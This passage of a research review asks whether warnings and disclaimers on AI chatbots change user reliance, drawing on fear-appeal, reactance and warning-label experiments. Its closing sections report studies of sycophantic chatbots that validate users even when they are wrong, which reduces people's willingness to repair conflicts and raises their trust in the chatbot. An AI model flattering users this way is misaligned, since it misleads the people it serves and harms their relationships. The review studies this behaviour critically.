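A fear appeal can say that an action works, that people are able to do it, or both. Bigsby and Albarracín tested both kinds of statement in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, counting only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they said the action works and 0.18 when they did not. Statements about people's ability to act made no detectable difference, with average effects of 0.29 when messages included them and 0.31 when they did not.

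They then looked at 19 comparisons from experiments that varied the efficacy information in a fear appeal. Adding response efficacy alone increased intentions and behaviour by 0.73, and adding both response efficacy and self-efficacy increased them by 0.81, a difference well within chance. They advise always including response efficacy.

Self-efficacy may still matter. Only one of the 84 manuscripts, a 1987 experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, varied self-efficacy information on its own. For that experiment, Tannenbaum and colleagues list the effect of the threat as 1.42 with no efficacy message, −0.11 with self-efficacy alone, 0.75 with response efficacy alone and 1.22 with both. Each figure comes from 40 people, and the pattern fits no theory of efficacy well.

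Telling people they can do something may also fail to convince them. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an analysis by Sheeran and colleagues of programmes that aimed to change how people saw a risk, not all of which were fear appeals. Programmes that raised only perceived response efficacy had an advantage of 0.38 over programmes that did not raise it. Programmes that raised both perceived response efficacy and perceived self-efficacy had an advantage of 0.98 over those that raised neither. Believing that one can act may therefore matter a good deal, even if a sentence of reassurance seldom produces that belief.

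### Do these findings apply to AI warnings?

Fear appeals lead people to protect themselves, and checking an AI's answer is a form of protection, so a frightening AI warning should lead people to check. But chatbots differ from smoking and vaccination in ways that weaken this argument.

Unlike a typical health warning, a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not describe any harm or give the chance that a particular answer is wrong. The closest messages in the health research stressed neither severity nor susceptibility, and their effect of 0.12 was not clearly above zero. A company could make the notice more alarming, but it could not honestly tell users that every answer is likely to be wrong when most are right. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while those about the environment averaged 0.06. The stakes of chatbot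 answers also vary, so a warning about the dose of a child's medicine might work like a health message, but one about a flight-change fee probably would not.

Computer security offers a closer comparison. *When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment with about 1,500 participants in five groups. Those who saw a prominent, high-threat warning reported more fear and stronger intentions to protect themselves than those who saw an inconspicuous, low-threat one. The differences were small, and the groups did not differ significantly in how vulnerable they felt. Intentions were slightly weaker with the inconspicuous warning than with no fear appeal, but not significantly. This suggests that small type under a chatbot's answers may do little, although the experiment's scores measured intentions, not behaviour, and no AI was involved.

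The source of a warning may also matter. Tannenbaum and colleagues lacked the data to compare sources, but they suggest that people may be more receptive to a respected institution than to a company with something to gain. Many fear appeals are public service announcements, whereas chatbot warnings come from the company that sells the product, or from the product itself. Users might dismiss these warnings as legal boilerplate, or take them more seriously because companies rarely criticise what they sell.

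Checking is also a repeated behaviour, since each new answer needs its own check. Fear appeals are about half as effective for repeated behaviours as for one-time actions such as vaccination. Suppose that 30% of users would check an important answer without any warning. Using Tannenbaum and colleagues' formula for converting between percentages and effect sizes, the d of 0.21 for repeated behaviours would raise this to about 39%, and even the 0.43 for one-time actions would raise it only to about 48%. Checking does resemble cancer screening, since both look for a problem that may already exist, but fear appeals were not reliably better at promoting detection than prevention.

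Most of the experiments also do not show whether people keep acting on the message. In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw it. A chatbot warning has to work for months on people who see it many times a day.

A more basic problem is that these researchers scored every change in one direction. This makes sense for smoking, because nobody is better off smoking more, but not for AI advice, which is often right. Suppose a researcher applied the same scoring to the worked example from earlier and counted every rejected answer as a success. The formula is:

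d = ln(odds ratio) / 1.81

The frightening warning reduced acceptance from 90% to 50% (odds ratio 9, d = 1.2), and the informative warning reduced it from 90% to 78% (odds ratio 2.5, d = 0.5). By these measures, the frightening warning would look more than twice as effective, although it led to 50 wrong decisions and the informative one led to 14. Even large effects in these meta-analyses cannot show that fear improves discrimination.

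This objection is much weaker if a warning gets people to check answers instead of distrusting them. Checking a right answer takes time, but a sound check will not lead anyone to reject it. Without a warning, the user in the example made 26 wrong decisions in 100. If she checked a random half of the answers and every check showed whether the answer was right, she would make about 13, nearly the same as after the informative warning. This would take 50 checks, many of them on answers she was already right to accept. A fear appeal could thus improve calibration without helping anyone spot doubtful answers, provided that people are willing to check and the checks are reliable.

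That depends on efficacy, which most general notices do little to provide. A label reading only that a chatbot can make mistakes describes a threat without offering a way to deal with it. Adding "check important information" recommends an action but does not tell the traveller where to look or why looking would help. Citizen Portal's label does better by pointing readers to the meeting video. For the traveller, an equivalent would be a link to the airline's fare rules, with a note that they settle whether her ticket carries a fee. This is response efficacy information, the kind with the best support in the health experiments. But some questions have no such check, such as whether the person asking was unfair to a friend.

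Unlike a smoker who cannot quit, a chatbot user can escape the danger at once by discarding the answer. This requires no skill and removes the risk of acting on a mistake, so users who cannot check an answer may reject it. In Witte's terms they are controlling the danger, but if the answer was right, they are also under-relying on the AI. Rejection is less attractive to a user who is in a hurry or has no other source of help. If the warning frightens her and she can neither check the answer nor do without it, Witte's model predicts that she will use it anyway and find a reason not to worry.

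## How people turn warnings aside

In *Defensive reactions to health-promoting information*, van 't Riet and Ruiter (2013) divide defensive dismissal into avoidance, denial, reappraisal and suppression. The traveller could scroll past the warning, decide that chatbots rarely get fares wrong, accept that they make such mistakes but tell herself that a simple question like hers is safe, or push the thought out of her mind.

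Warnings can also fail without frightening anyone. The traveller might resent being told what to do, or take the warning as a sign that the chatbot is honest and therefore reliable. A reminder that a chatbot is an AI might hurt someone who depends on it for company. All of these people noticed the warning, but people become less likely to notice a warning the more often it appears.

### Looking away from a threat

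A frightening picture can catch people's attention and then quickly lose it. *Increased attention but more efficient disengagement* (2010) tested this with 29 students, some of whom smoked. They saw pictures about smoking and then responded to a target that appeared either where the picture had been or on the opposite side. To study their attention, the researchers recorded the P300, an electrical response in the brain.

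When the target appeared in the same place as the picture, frightening pictures produced a larger P300 than mild ones in both smokers and non-smokers, a sign that these pictures attracted attention. When the target appeared on the opposite side, smokers had a smaller P300 after frightening pictures than after mild ones. The researchers concluded that smokers shifted their attention away from a threat more easily when it concerned them. But reaction times did not show this pattern, and the sample of 29 people was small for comparing two groups.

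In *Eye movement responses to health messages on cigarette packages*, Kessels and Ruiter (2012) followed up with an eye-tracking experiment on 23 smokers and 41 non-smokers. Participants looked at 16 mock cigarette packets for ten seconds each. Each packet had a threatening or mild photo and a line of text that either described a risk of smoking or offered help with quitting. The table shows how long people looked at the text, in milliseconds per syllable.

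| Photo | Text | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | Help with quitting | 179 | 155 |
| Threatening | Risk | 148 | 171 |
| Mild | Help with quitting | 188 | 181 |
| Mild | Risk | 150 | 141 |

Smokers looked longer at advice on quitting than at the risks of smoking, which Kessels and Ruiter see as a sign of defensiveness. They had expected a threatening photo to strengthen this preference, but it was about as large with a mild one (31 milliseconds against 37), while the non-smokers' preference reversed. Smokers may have found the advice more useful than risks they had heard about many times. Either way, the result favours warnings that include something the reader can do.

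People also judge evidence more harshly when it threatens a habit. Kessels and Ruiter describe a 1992 experiment by Liberman and Chaiken on claims that caffeine was linked to fibrocystic disease, a breast condition. Coffee drinkers were more critical than other people of information supporting the link, and less critical of information questioning it. Someone who relies on a chatbot throughout her working day has a similar reason to find fault with warnings about it. If the comparison holds, the heaviest users will resist warnings most, but none of these experiments involved AI.

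### Defensive people may still act

*Neural correlates of cigarette health warning avoidance among smokers* cites interviews in which 36% of regular smokers said they tried to avoid the warnings on cigarette packets, for instance by using a cigarette case or asking the shop for a packet with a different warning. But such defences may not stop people from changing their behaviour. Van 't Riet and Ruiter argue that defensive reactions can occur alongside healthy ones, and can even encourage them. *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk*, a meta-analysis of fear appeals, proposes a model in which defensive thinking makes these messages more effective. This could happen if a frightened person looks for reassurance and finds it in the recommended action.

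Some kinds of defence may do more harm than others, but researchers have not settled which is worst. van 't Riet and Ruiter suggest that reappraisal is the most likely to hinder healthy behaviour. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* measured three of the four defences in 230 adults, mostly Mexican, who took an online course about unhealthy habits. Only suppression was associated with a weaker intention to change. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so those who had no plans to change may have suppressed the information for that reason. Adding practical advice before or after the threat made no significant difference to their intentions.

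### Thinking the risk is for other people

A person can fully agree with a warning and still think it is meant for someone else. Communication researchers study a closely related belief called the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. The traveller may accept that ChatGPT makes mistakes and that people lose money by believing them, but assume that she would notice a mistake herself. In terms of Witte's model, she accepts that the threat is severe but not that she is susceptible to it. A general notice does not correct this assumption because it is not about her in particular.

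The difference between how people see themselves and others is large and consistent. A meta-analysis of 32 studies, co-written by Dupagne (2000), put its average size at r = 0.50. In *Understanding the third-person perception*, Sun, Pan and Shen (2008) analysed 106 studies and found that the difference did not depend on how researchers ran the studies.

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans, who tended to consider themselves better than others at using ChatGPT critically. The size of this perceived gap was related to how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not to how much they actually knew. People who perceived a larger gap were less likely to support government regulation of ChatGPT and more likely to support teaching people how to use it, perhaps because they thought others needed the lessons.

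Some people who think they are better than most at spotting a chatbot's mistakes are right. *Not All Perceptual Gaps Were Created Equal* argues that a perceived gap between oneself and others is a bias only if it exaggerates a real difference. A pharmacist, for example, probably is better than most people at spotting a chatbot's mistakes about medicines.

By contrast, the 726 people surveyed by Fu and Li (2026) in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* recognised that AI-generated misinformation could easily influence them too. The two surveys may not conflict, since people can admit that a convincing fake would fool them and still think they use ChatGPT carefully. Fu and Li also found that people who saw themselves or others as more affected were more likely to take corrective action.

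Neither survey measured how people respond to a warning about a chatbot's answer. For reliance, whether the traveller overestimates her own ability to catch errors matters more than whether she thinks she is better than other people. Such overconfidence would be harmful, because people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed were poor at telling right advice from wrong. Researchers could measure this overconfidence by asking participants how many errors they expect to catch in a set of answers, then counting how many they do catch.

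### Resenting the instruction

Reactance is resistance to a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. People who feel it become angry and think of objections, and they may ignore the message or do what it forbids to show that they still can. They can feel it without being afraid. The traveller might dislike an app giving her orders even if she isn't worried about the fee.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, to examine each step from forceful wording to failed persuasion. The results broadly fit the theory. According to Petrova's news report on the analysis, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (2026), words such as "must" and "have to" made people feel that their choices were being restricted. Those who felt this were angrier, had more negative thoughts about the message, and were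 less likely to agree with it or intend to follow it. This last link was consistent but fairly weak, and results varied widely between experiments.

A separate meta-analysis of 33 studies, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), gives average effect sizes for the main steps:

| Relationship | Average r |
|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | 0.21 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | 0.17 |
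| Forceful wording and reactance overall | 0.20 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 |

Multiplying the steps gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses through reactance. The loss is about 0.05 through anger (0.21 × −0.23) and 0.03 through negative thoughts (0.17 × −0.18). Even the sum, 0.08, is small, and it probably counts some of the same reaction twice, since Ma and colleagues treat anger and negative thoughts as inseparable. The true loss could be smaller still if some people were angry with a message because they already disagreed with it.

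Experiments may also test warnings that are more forceful than real ones. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a paper on organ donation, notes that an earlier study used wording that no campaign was likely to adopt, including "Stop the denial!" Forceful wording seems to provoke reactance only if readers feel that someone is restricting their choice. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* reports an experiment in which forceful wording made people feel this way, and the feeling predicted reactance. Once the researchers controlled for that feeling, the wording had almost no effect on reactance.

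Here are two versions of a warning that the traveller might see:

- "This answer may be wrong. You must check the airline's fare rules before you change your flight."
- "This answer may be wrong. You could check the airline's fare rules before you change your flight."

The two wordings describe the same risk and recommend the same check, so comparing them in an experiment would isolate the effect of the command. The health research suggests that "must" would annoy more people but have little effect on how many checked. "Could" makes the check sound optional. The note suggested earlier, that the fare rules settle whether her ticket carries a fee, avoids both problems because it gives her a reason instead of an instruction. For a child's medicine, where a mistake could be dangerous, a direct instruction to confirm the dose with a pharmacist is probably worth some annoyance.

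According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, some people are much more prone to reactance than others, and several studies have found more of it in younger people. This could be a problem for California's break reminders, and is a reason to test their wording on teenagers.

A warning that annoys people may still work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites a four-country study by Cho and colleagues in which smokers who reacted more strongly against cigarette labels were slightly more likely to try to quit. They may have been annoyed because they had read the labels and taken them seriously. A company that dropped every warning its users complained about could therefore remove some that worked.

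### Mistaking candour for competence

A warning can also make people trust a chatbot more. Suppose a used-car dealer mentions that a car's air conditioning is weak. The buyer may reason that a dishonest dealer would have kept quiet, and so believe the rest of what the dealer says. Psychologists call a message two-sided if it includes both favourable and unfavourable information. *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* explains that people find the source of a two-sided message more credible than that of a one-sided message, although they tend to like the message itself less.

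Outside advertising, messages that raise an objection and then rebut it are, on average, more credible and more persuasive than messages that leave it out. Messages that raise an objection without rebutting it are no more credible and are less persuasive. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" has no rebuttal, so it should not make the answer above it more convincing. A notice that also described how thoroughly the company tests its model would be closer to a rebuttal, and could increase reliance. But chatbot notices are neither advertisements nor arguments, so this research is only a rough guide to their effects.

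The evidence from AI is much more limited. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in a banner at the top or in plain or bold type at the end. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox.

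The comment illustrates the idea, but the survey does not establish that disclaimers increase trust. The placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. Their average rating on a five-point scale was 3.40 when the disclaimer was in bold type and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People who saw no disclaimer could not have been influenced by one, so the question probably measured something else. Todkar's trust results compare subjects and styles of persuasion, not the same paragraph with and without a disclaimer. The survey also did not measure reliance.

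Even if the effect is real, it is not always a mistake. Someone who learns that a chatbot admits its limits has some reason to think it more honest, though not more accurate. The error is to assume that it will also flag its individual wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot tells the traveller that it is unsure about the change fee but states her baggage allowance without any caveat. She will naturally trust the baggage allowance more. That is sensible if the chatbot hedges mostly when it is likely to be wrong, but risky if it hedges at random. A general notice that the chatbot can be wrong gives her no reason to trust its unhedged answers more.

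### Reminders that hurt

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the "not human" reminders New York and California now require may harm the people they are meant to protect. UWM News' *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* (2026) summarises their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that February.

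Lawmakers hope that reminding people a chatbot has no human feelings will make them less attached to it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo reply that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. They suggest that a reminder could even strengthen the attachment, because people confide in chatbots partly because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and confiding creates closeness. Interviewed for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius drew on their earlier study of Replika, a companion chatbot whose users formed long friendships and romances with it even though it was openly advertised as an AI.

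They also worry that reminders could cause distress. A lonely person may take comfort from a chatbot and still be sad that it is not human, and a reminder could bring up that sadness at the worst moment. In the most extreme case, they fear, a vulnerable user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They expect reminders to do less harm when the conversation is less emotional.

This argument rests on related evidence. No experiment appears to have tested it directly by randomly assigning users of companion chatbots to see reminders or not. Laestadius told Kokal that such a study would be difficult because the people of most interest are in emotional crisis, which researchers can hardly recreate in a laboratory and would struggle to get ethical approval to study. The chatbot companies hold the relevant data, and she would like them to share it and commit to publishing whatever researchers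 find.

The related evidence makes the concern plausible. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that there seemed to be nobody else. The passage does not show that a reminder caused the sadness or would have made it worse. Laestadius also told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal when their chatbot behaved erratically. An unexpected change in a companion's personality may be much more upsetting than a standard notice from the company, so this is weak evidence about reminders.

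There is also a case for reminders. According to Kokal, an American Psychological Association expert panel has encouraged developers to include them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes the risk that users will mistake simulated empathy for the ability to provide therapy. People can make this mistake even when they know a chatbot is a machine. Laestadius acknowledges that people may know a chatbot is not human but feel that it is a little sentient. A reminder might weaken that feeling even if it told them nothing new.

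It is uncertain whether reminding people that a chatbot is not human would help. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika every day or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the study followed 183 participants for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more human reported that it had a greater effect on how they dealt with other people. Reminders that made it seem less human might reduce this effect, but the researchers did not test them. They also did not control how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so something else about these participants could explain the link.

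The wording may decide whether a reminder helps. "You are talking to an AI" gives a lonely person nothing to act on. A message could instead explain what the chatbot cannot do, such as judge whether she is in danger, and tell her how to reach a person who can. That would address the mistake about therapy and offer her some help. MSUToday (2026), from Campos-Castillo's university, reports that Campos-Castillo and Laestadius want researchers to identify the best phrasing.

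They also want researchers to study timing, including when a chatbot should pause its reminders. New York's three-hour rule leaves little room for pauses, although an operator could show a reminder early, before a conversation becomes distressing. Laestadius told Kokal that chatbots should still never lie to users about what they are, and that companies should not be allowed to market them in ways that leave this unclear.

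## Experiments with warnings on AI chatbots

Several teams have directly tested warnings about mistakes or flattery in AI advice, so we no longer have to rely only on research on cigarettes and vaccines. Most of the warnings changed people's behaviour less than one might hope, but the evidence that they do nothing is weaker than some of the papers' titles suggest.

### A disclaimer tested on two tasks

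In Bo and colleagues' experiment on reasoning puzzles and jars, 100 of the 400 participants saw a disclaimer with every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", and the stated reason was "I may not have complete information about your context". A control group saw the same advice without the disclaimer. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for people to see good and bad advice about equally often.

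Each participant attempted two puzzles and two jars and could earn a small bonus for accurate answers. The table compares the two groups. The last two columns give sensitivity and response bias, calculated here from Bo and colleagues' rates. The jar results use three thresholds for how large a shift towards the AI's number counts as reliance.

| Task | Group | RLR | RSR | ARR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
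| Puzzles | Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Puzzles | Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Jars, any shift | Control | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.30 | −1.19 |
| Jars, any shift | Disclaimer | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.17 | 0.57 | −1.06 |
| Jars, over half | Control | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, over half | Disclaimer | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| Jars, near-complete | Control | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
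| Jars, near-complete | Disclaimer | 0.39 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

On the puzzles, people who saw the disclaimer rejected more of the wrong advice (56% against 44%, p = 0.05). They also accepted slightly more of the right advice, though that difference could be due to chance. Their ARR was significantly higher (p = 0.04). Sensitivity more than doubled while response bias hardly changed, so people seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong without becoming more reluctant to accept advice in general. When they adopted the AI's answer, their confidence also rose less if the answer was wrong than if it was right, a difference not found in any other group.

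On the jars, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ARR under any definition of reliance. People moved less towards the AI's number overall (p = 0.03). When reliance was defined as moving more than half the distance, sensitivity was the same in both groups and only the response bias changed. Under the strictest definition, people rejected significantly more bad advice (p = 0.02), but they also seemed to accept less good advice. Much of the increase in the ARR, to 1.91 in the last row, comes from added caution.

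The gain on the puzzles may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also tested two other interventions, highlighting uncertain words and giving advice that only implied its answer. For each of the three interventions, they made one ARR comparison on the puzzles and three on the jars. Of these 12 comparisons, only this one was significant (p = 0.04), and one such result would be unsurprising even if none of the interventions worked. The gain also rests on just two puzzles, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many puzzles they got right in the end.

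If the gain is real, the tasks may have differed because participants could follow the disclaimer's advice to verify on one task but hardly at all on the other. A reasoning puzzle contains everything needed to check an answer, so a participant who remembers to verify can reread the passage. The jar photographs hide many of the beans, and Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult anything else. The disclaimer also added less time than the other two interventions, so any extra checking must have been quick. Bo and colleagues instead suggest that because the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, some people may have adopted it as a shortcut while others disregarded it.

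### Notices that changed little

Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial of a warning more like the label under the traveller's answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had medical students use ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, with or without the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The notice did not change how much of the diagnostic advice the students took. Medical students know enough to question a diagnosis, so they should be better placed than most users to act on a warning, but a notice this short gives them no reason to question one diagnosis more than another.

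In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) mentioned earlier, a message discrediting AI as a source did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Participants saw the message before the claims, so they could have read them more critically. But people may readily agree that AI is unreliable in general and still see nothing wrong with a particular sentence.

In another experiment, reported in *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also saw a disclaimer about the uncertainty of the chatbot's training data. The disclaimer had no significant effect even on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more. A statement about training data may be too remote from the answer to help, because readers still have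 to work out whether uncertain sources make the advice about sunscreen wrong.

Greussing and colleagues point out that a disclaimer can work only if people notice and remember it, which they often do not. They also cite a more encouraging 2019 experiment in which Spence and colleagues made people suspicious about the accuracy of a robot that delivered news. Those people found the news less credible and were less inclined to act on it. Neither result shows whether calibration improved.

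Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed, though they are among the easiest for an organisation to add. Fixed text can do better if it identifies the kind of answer to doubt. They cite Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who gave people descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. In all three areas tested, people then detected errors better and relied on the AI more appropriately. The traveller's chatbot might carry a notice that it often confuses the rules for discounted and full-price tickets. Every user would see the same notice, but it would give her a reason to check this answer and not one about the airport's opening hours.

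### Warnings that reduced reliance on wrong advice

Three experiments had clearer success. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Depending on the version of the task, a larger share of dark or of light cells meant that the patient was ill. A fictitious AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. Its mistakes were all of one kind, either missing the disease or finding it in healthy patients. Participants then diagnosed another 25 pictures without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

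In the first experiment, people who learned the AI's error rate followed fewer of its wrong recommendations and acquired less of its bias than people who learned its accuracy rate. In the second, with 198 participants, a general warning about errors and bias in AI reduced the bias people acquired, compared with no warning.

The third experiment added a group that saw the warning but worked without the AI throughout. The warning again somewhat reduced errors among people who used the AI, but they still made more errors than those who worked alone. The direction of the AI's mistakes made no significant difference in either of the last two experiments.

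The most plausible reason a general warning worked here, when "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not work on medical students, is that participants could see the evidence for themselves. In an earlier study with a similar task, Vicente and Matute had found that participants classified the pictures well without help and that the AI's errors were noticeable. A warned participant could therefore check the AI by looking at the cells, and she lost little by ignoring it because her own judgement was good. The traveller has no picture to look at, and if she ignores the chatbot, she still doesn't know whether there is a fee.

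The AI's consistency may also have helped, because someone who notices the same mistake several times can learn when to expect it. A chatbot's mistakes may have no pattern that a user can spot. People could also have followed fewer wrong recommendations simply because they were more suspicious of the AI in general. Bo and colleagues' puzzles therefore remain the best evidence, though thin, that a general notice can help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

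### Warnings about flattery

Sycophancy often concerns the user's own conduct rather than outside matters such as fares or tissue samples. In such cases the user has a stake in the answer, and nobody can look up whether it is right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict than people who used a less agreeable chatbot. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its responses higher and were more likely to want to use it again.

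*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels could offset the influence of a sycophantic chatbot. The researchers recruited people who had experienced a dispute, such as one about excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business, and analysed answers from 2,610 of them. Each person discussed a real dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

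One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the conversation for its whole length:

- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact banner repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behaviour "has been shown to have negative impacts" on people's relationships and well-being.

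The table shows how much each group differed from the group without a label, in standard deviations. The last two rows include 95% intervals. A label that protected people would make them less sure they were in the right and more willing to repair the conflict.

| Outcome | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No reliable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
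| Perceived objectivity | No reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | No reliable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of responses | No reliable change | No reliable change | −0.14 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

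The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. It is similar to the notice that New York requires companion chatbots to give, so lawmakers should not expect that notice to protect people from flattery. The experiment does not settle whether such reminders distress lonely users, because the researchers did not select participants for loneliness or measure distress.

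The other two banners only slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. The impact banner, which added the harm to relationships and well-being, lowered the perceived quality of the chatbot's responses but otherwise did no better than the milder sycophancy banner. Neither reliably changed how people saw the conflict or what they intended to do about it.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warning labels change how people perceive a sycophantic AI but do not reduce its influence, so the labels may give a false sense of protection. They cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

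### Was the influence really unchanged?

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that the label had no effect, or that the experiment was not precise enough to detect one. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore chose in advance the smallest effect they cared about, 0.15 standard deviations, which is enough to move the average person to about the 56th percentile of the unlabelled group. They would count a label as ineffective only if the 95% interval excluded an improvement that large.

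By this rule, only two of the six comparisons clearly show a banner to be ineffective, which is less than the study's title suggests. An effective banner would lower participants' belief that they were in the right. The intervals for this outcome reach −0.19 for the sycophancy banner and −0.20 for the impact banner, so both include effects that the researchers had decided would matter. The basic banner's interval ends at −0.15, right at the limit. For willingness to repair the conflict, the intervals rule out a meaningful improvement from the basic banner (at most 0.14) and the impact banner (at most 0.09), but not from the sycophancy banner (at most 0.17).

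The gap between perception and influence is also narrower than it looks. The impact banner reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, which is statistically significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which is not. These effects are almost the same size. With about 650 people in each group, an effect of 0.11 is barely significant, so a small chance difference could have made both results significant or neither. The evidence for a gap is much stronger for willingness to repair the conflict, where the impact banner's estimated effect is practically zero.

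Everyone in this experiment used the sycophantic chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the flattery's effect the label removed. If flattery raised people's belief that they were right by 0.2, a label that lowered it by 0.09 would undo nearly half of the effect, but if flattery raised it by 0.9, the label would undo only a tenth.

The researchers scored all self-doubt and willingness to apologise as improvements, much as health researchers score every reduction in smoking, but some participants were presumably in the right. A woman who left an abusive colleague off a guest list has nothing to apologise for, and a label that persuaded her otherwise would have done harm. To measure calibration, the researchers would need to use disputes on which independent judges agree, and check whether labels changed people's minds only when those people were wrong.

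### Why people might distrust a flatterer and still believe it

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap, if it is real. They propose that a label affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood and cared for, which none of the banners changed. They also cite research by Chan and Sengupta, who found that flattery between people continued to influence its targets' behaviour after they had recognised it as insincere. This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment did not test it, because nothing in it changed how well understood people felt.

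They also suspect that people did not apply the warning to themselves. The sycophancy banner includes the words "even when you are wrong", and a person who is sure she behaved well will assume they do not describe her. On a factual question, she might at least wonder whether she was wrong. Here the chatbot influences her by making her surer that she is right, so the more it influences her, the less relevant the warning seems.

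Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels could make people feel that they understand the system and so rely on it more. They cite, among other works, an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025) in which a short lesson on AI did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. That result shows that some teaching fails to help, but not that it increases reliance. In Ibrahim and colleagues' own experiment, none of the banners made people reliably more confident that they were right.

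A simpler explanation is that the banners did not supply what the conversation left out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that the sycophantic chatbot was much less likely than the other chatbot to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Suppose a man tells the sycophantic chatbot that he skipped his sister's birthday party because she had been rude to him, and it sends eight replies about why his feelings were understandable. The banner may lead him to discount the praise, but he still has not heard how his sister saw the evening, and the banner gives him no new reason to call her.

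Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend changing the chatbot's behaviour too, for instance by having it include several perspectives or ask questions before it takes a side. Companies may be reluctant to do this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a recent OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

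Yet the 200 people who discussed policy questions with these chatbots rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, but users of the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident than users of the ordinary one. Here too, people's ratings of a chatbot were a poor guide to its effect on their views, although this experiment involved no warning.

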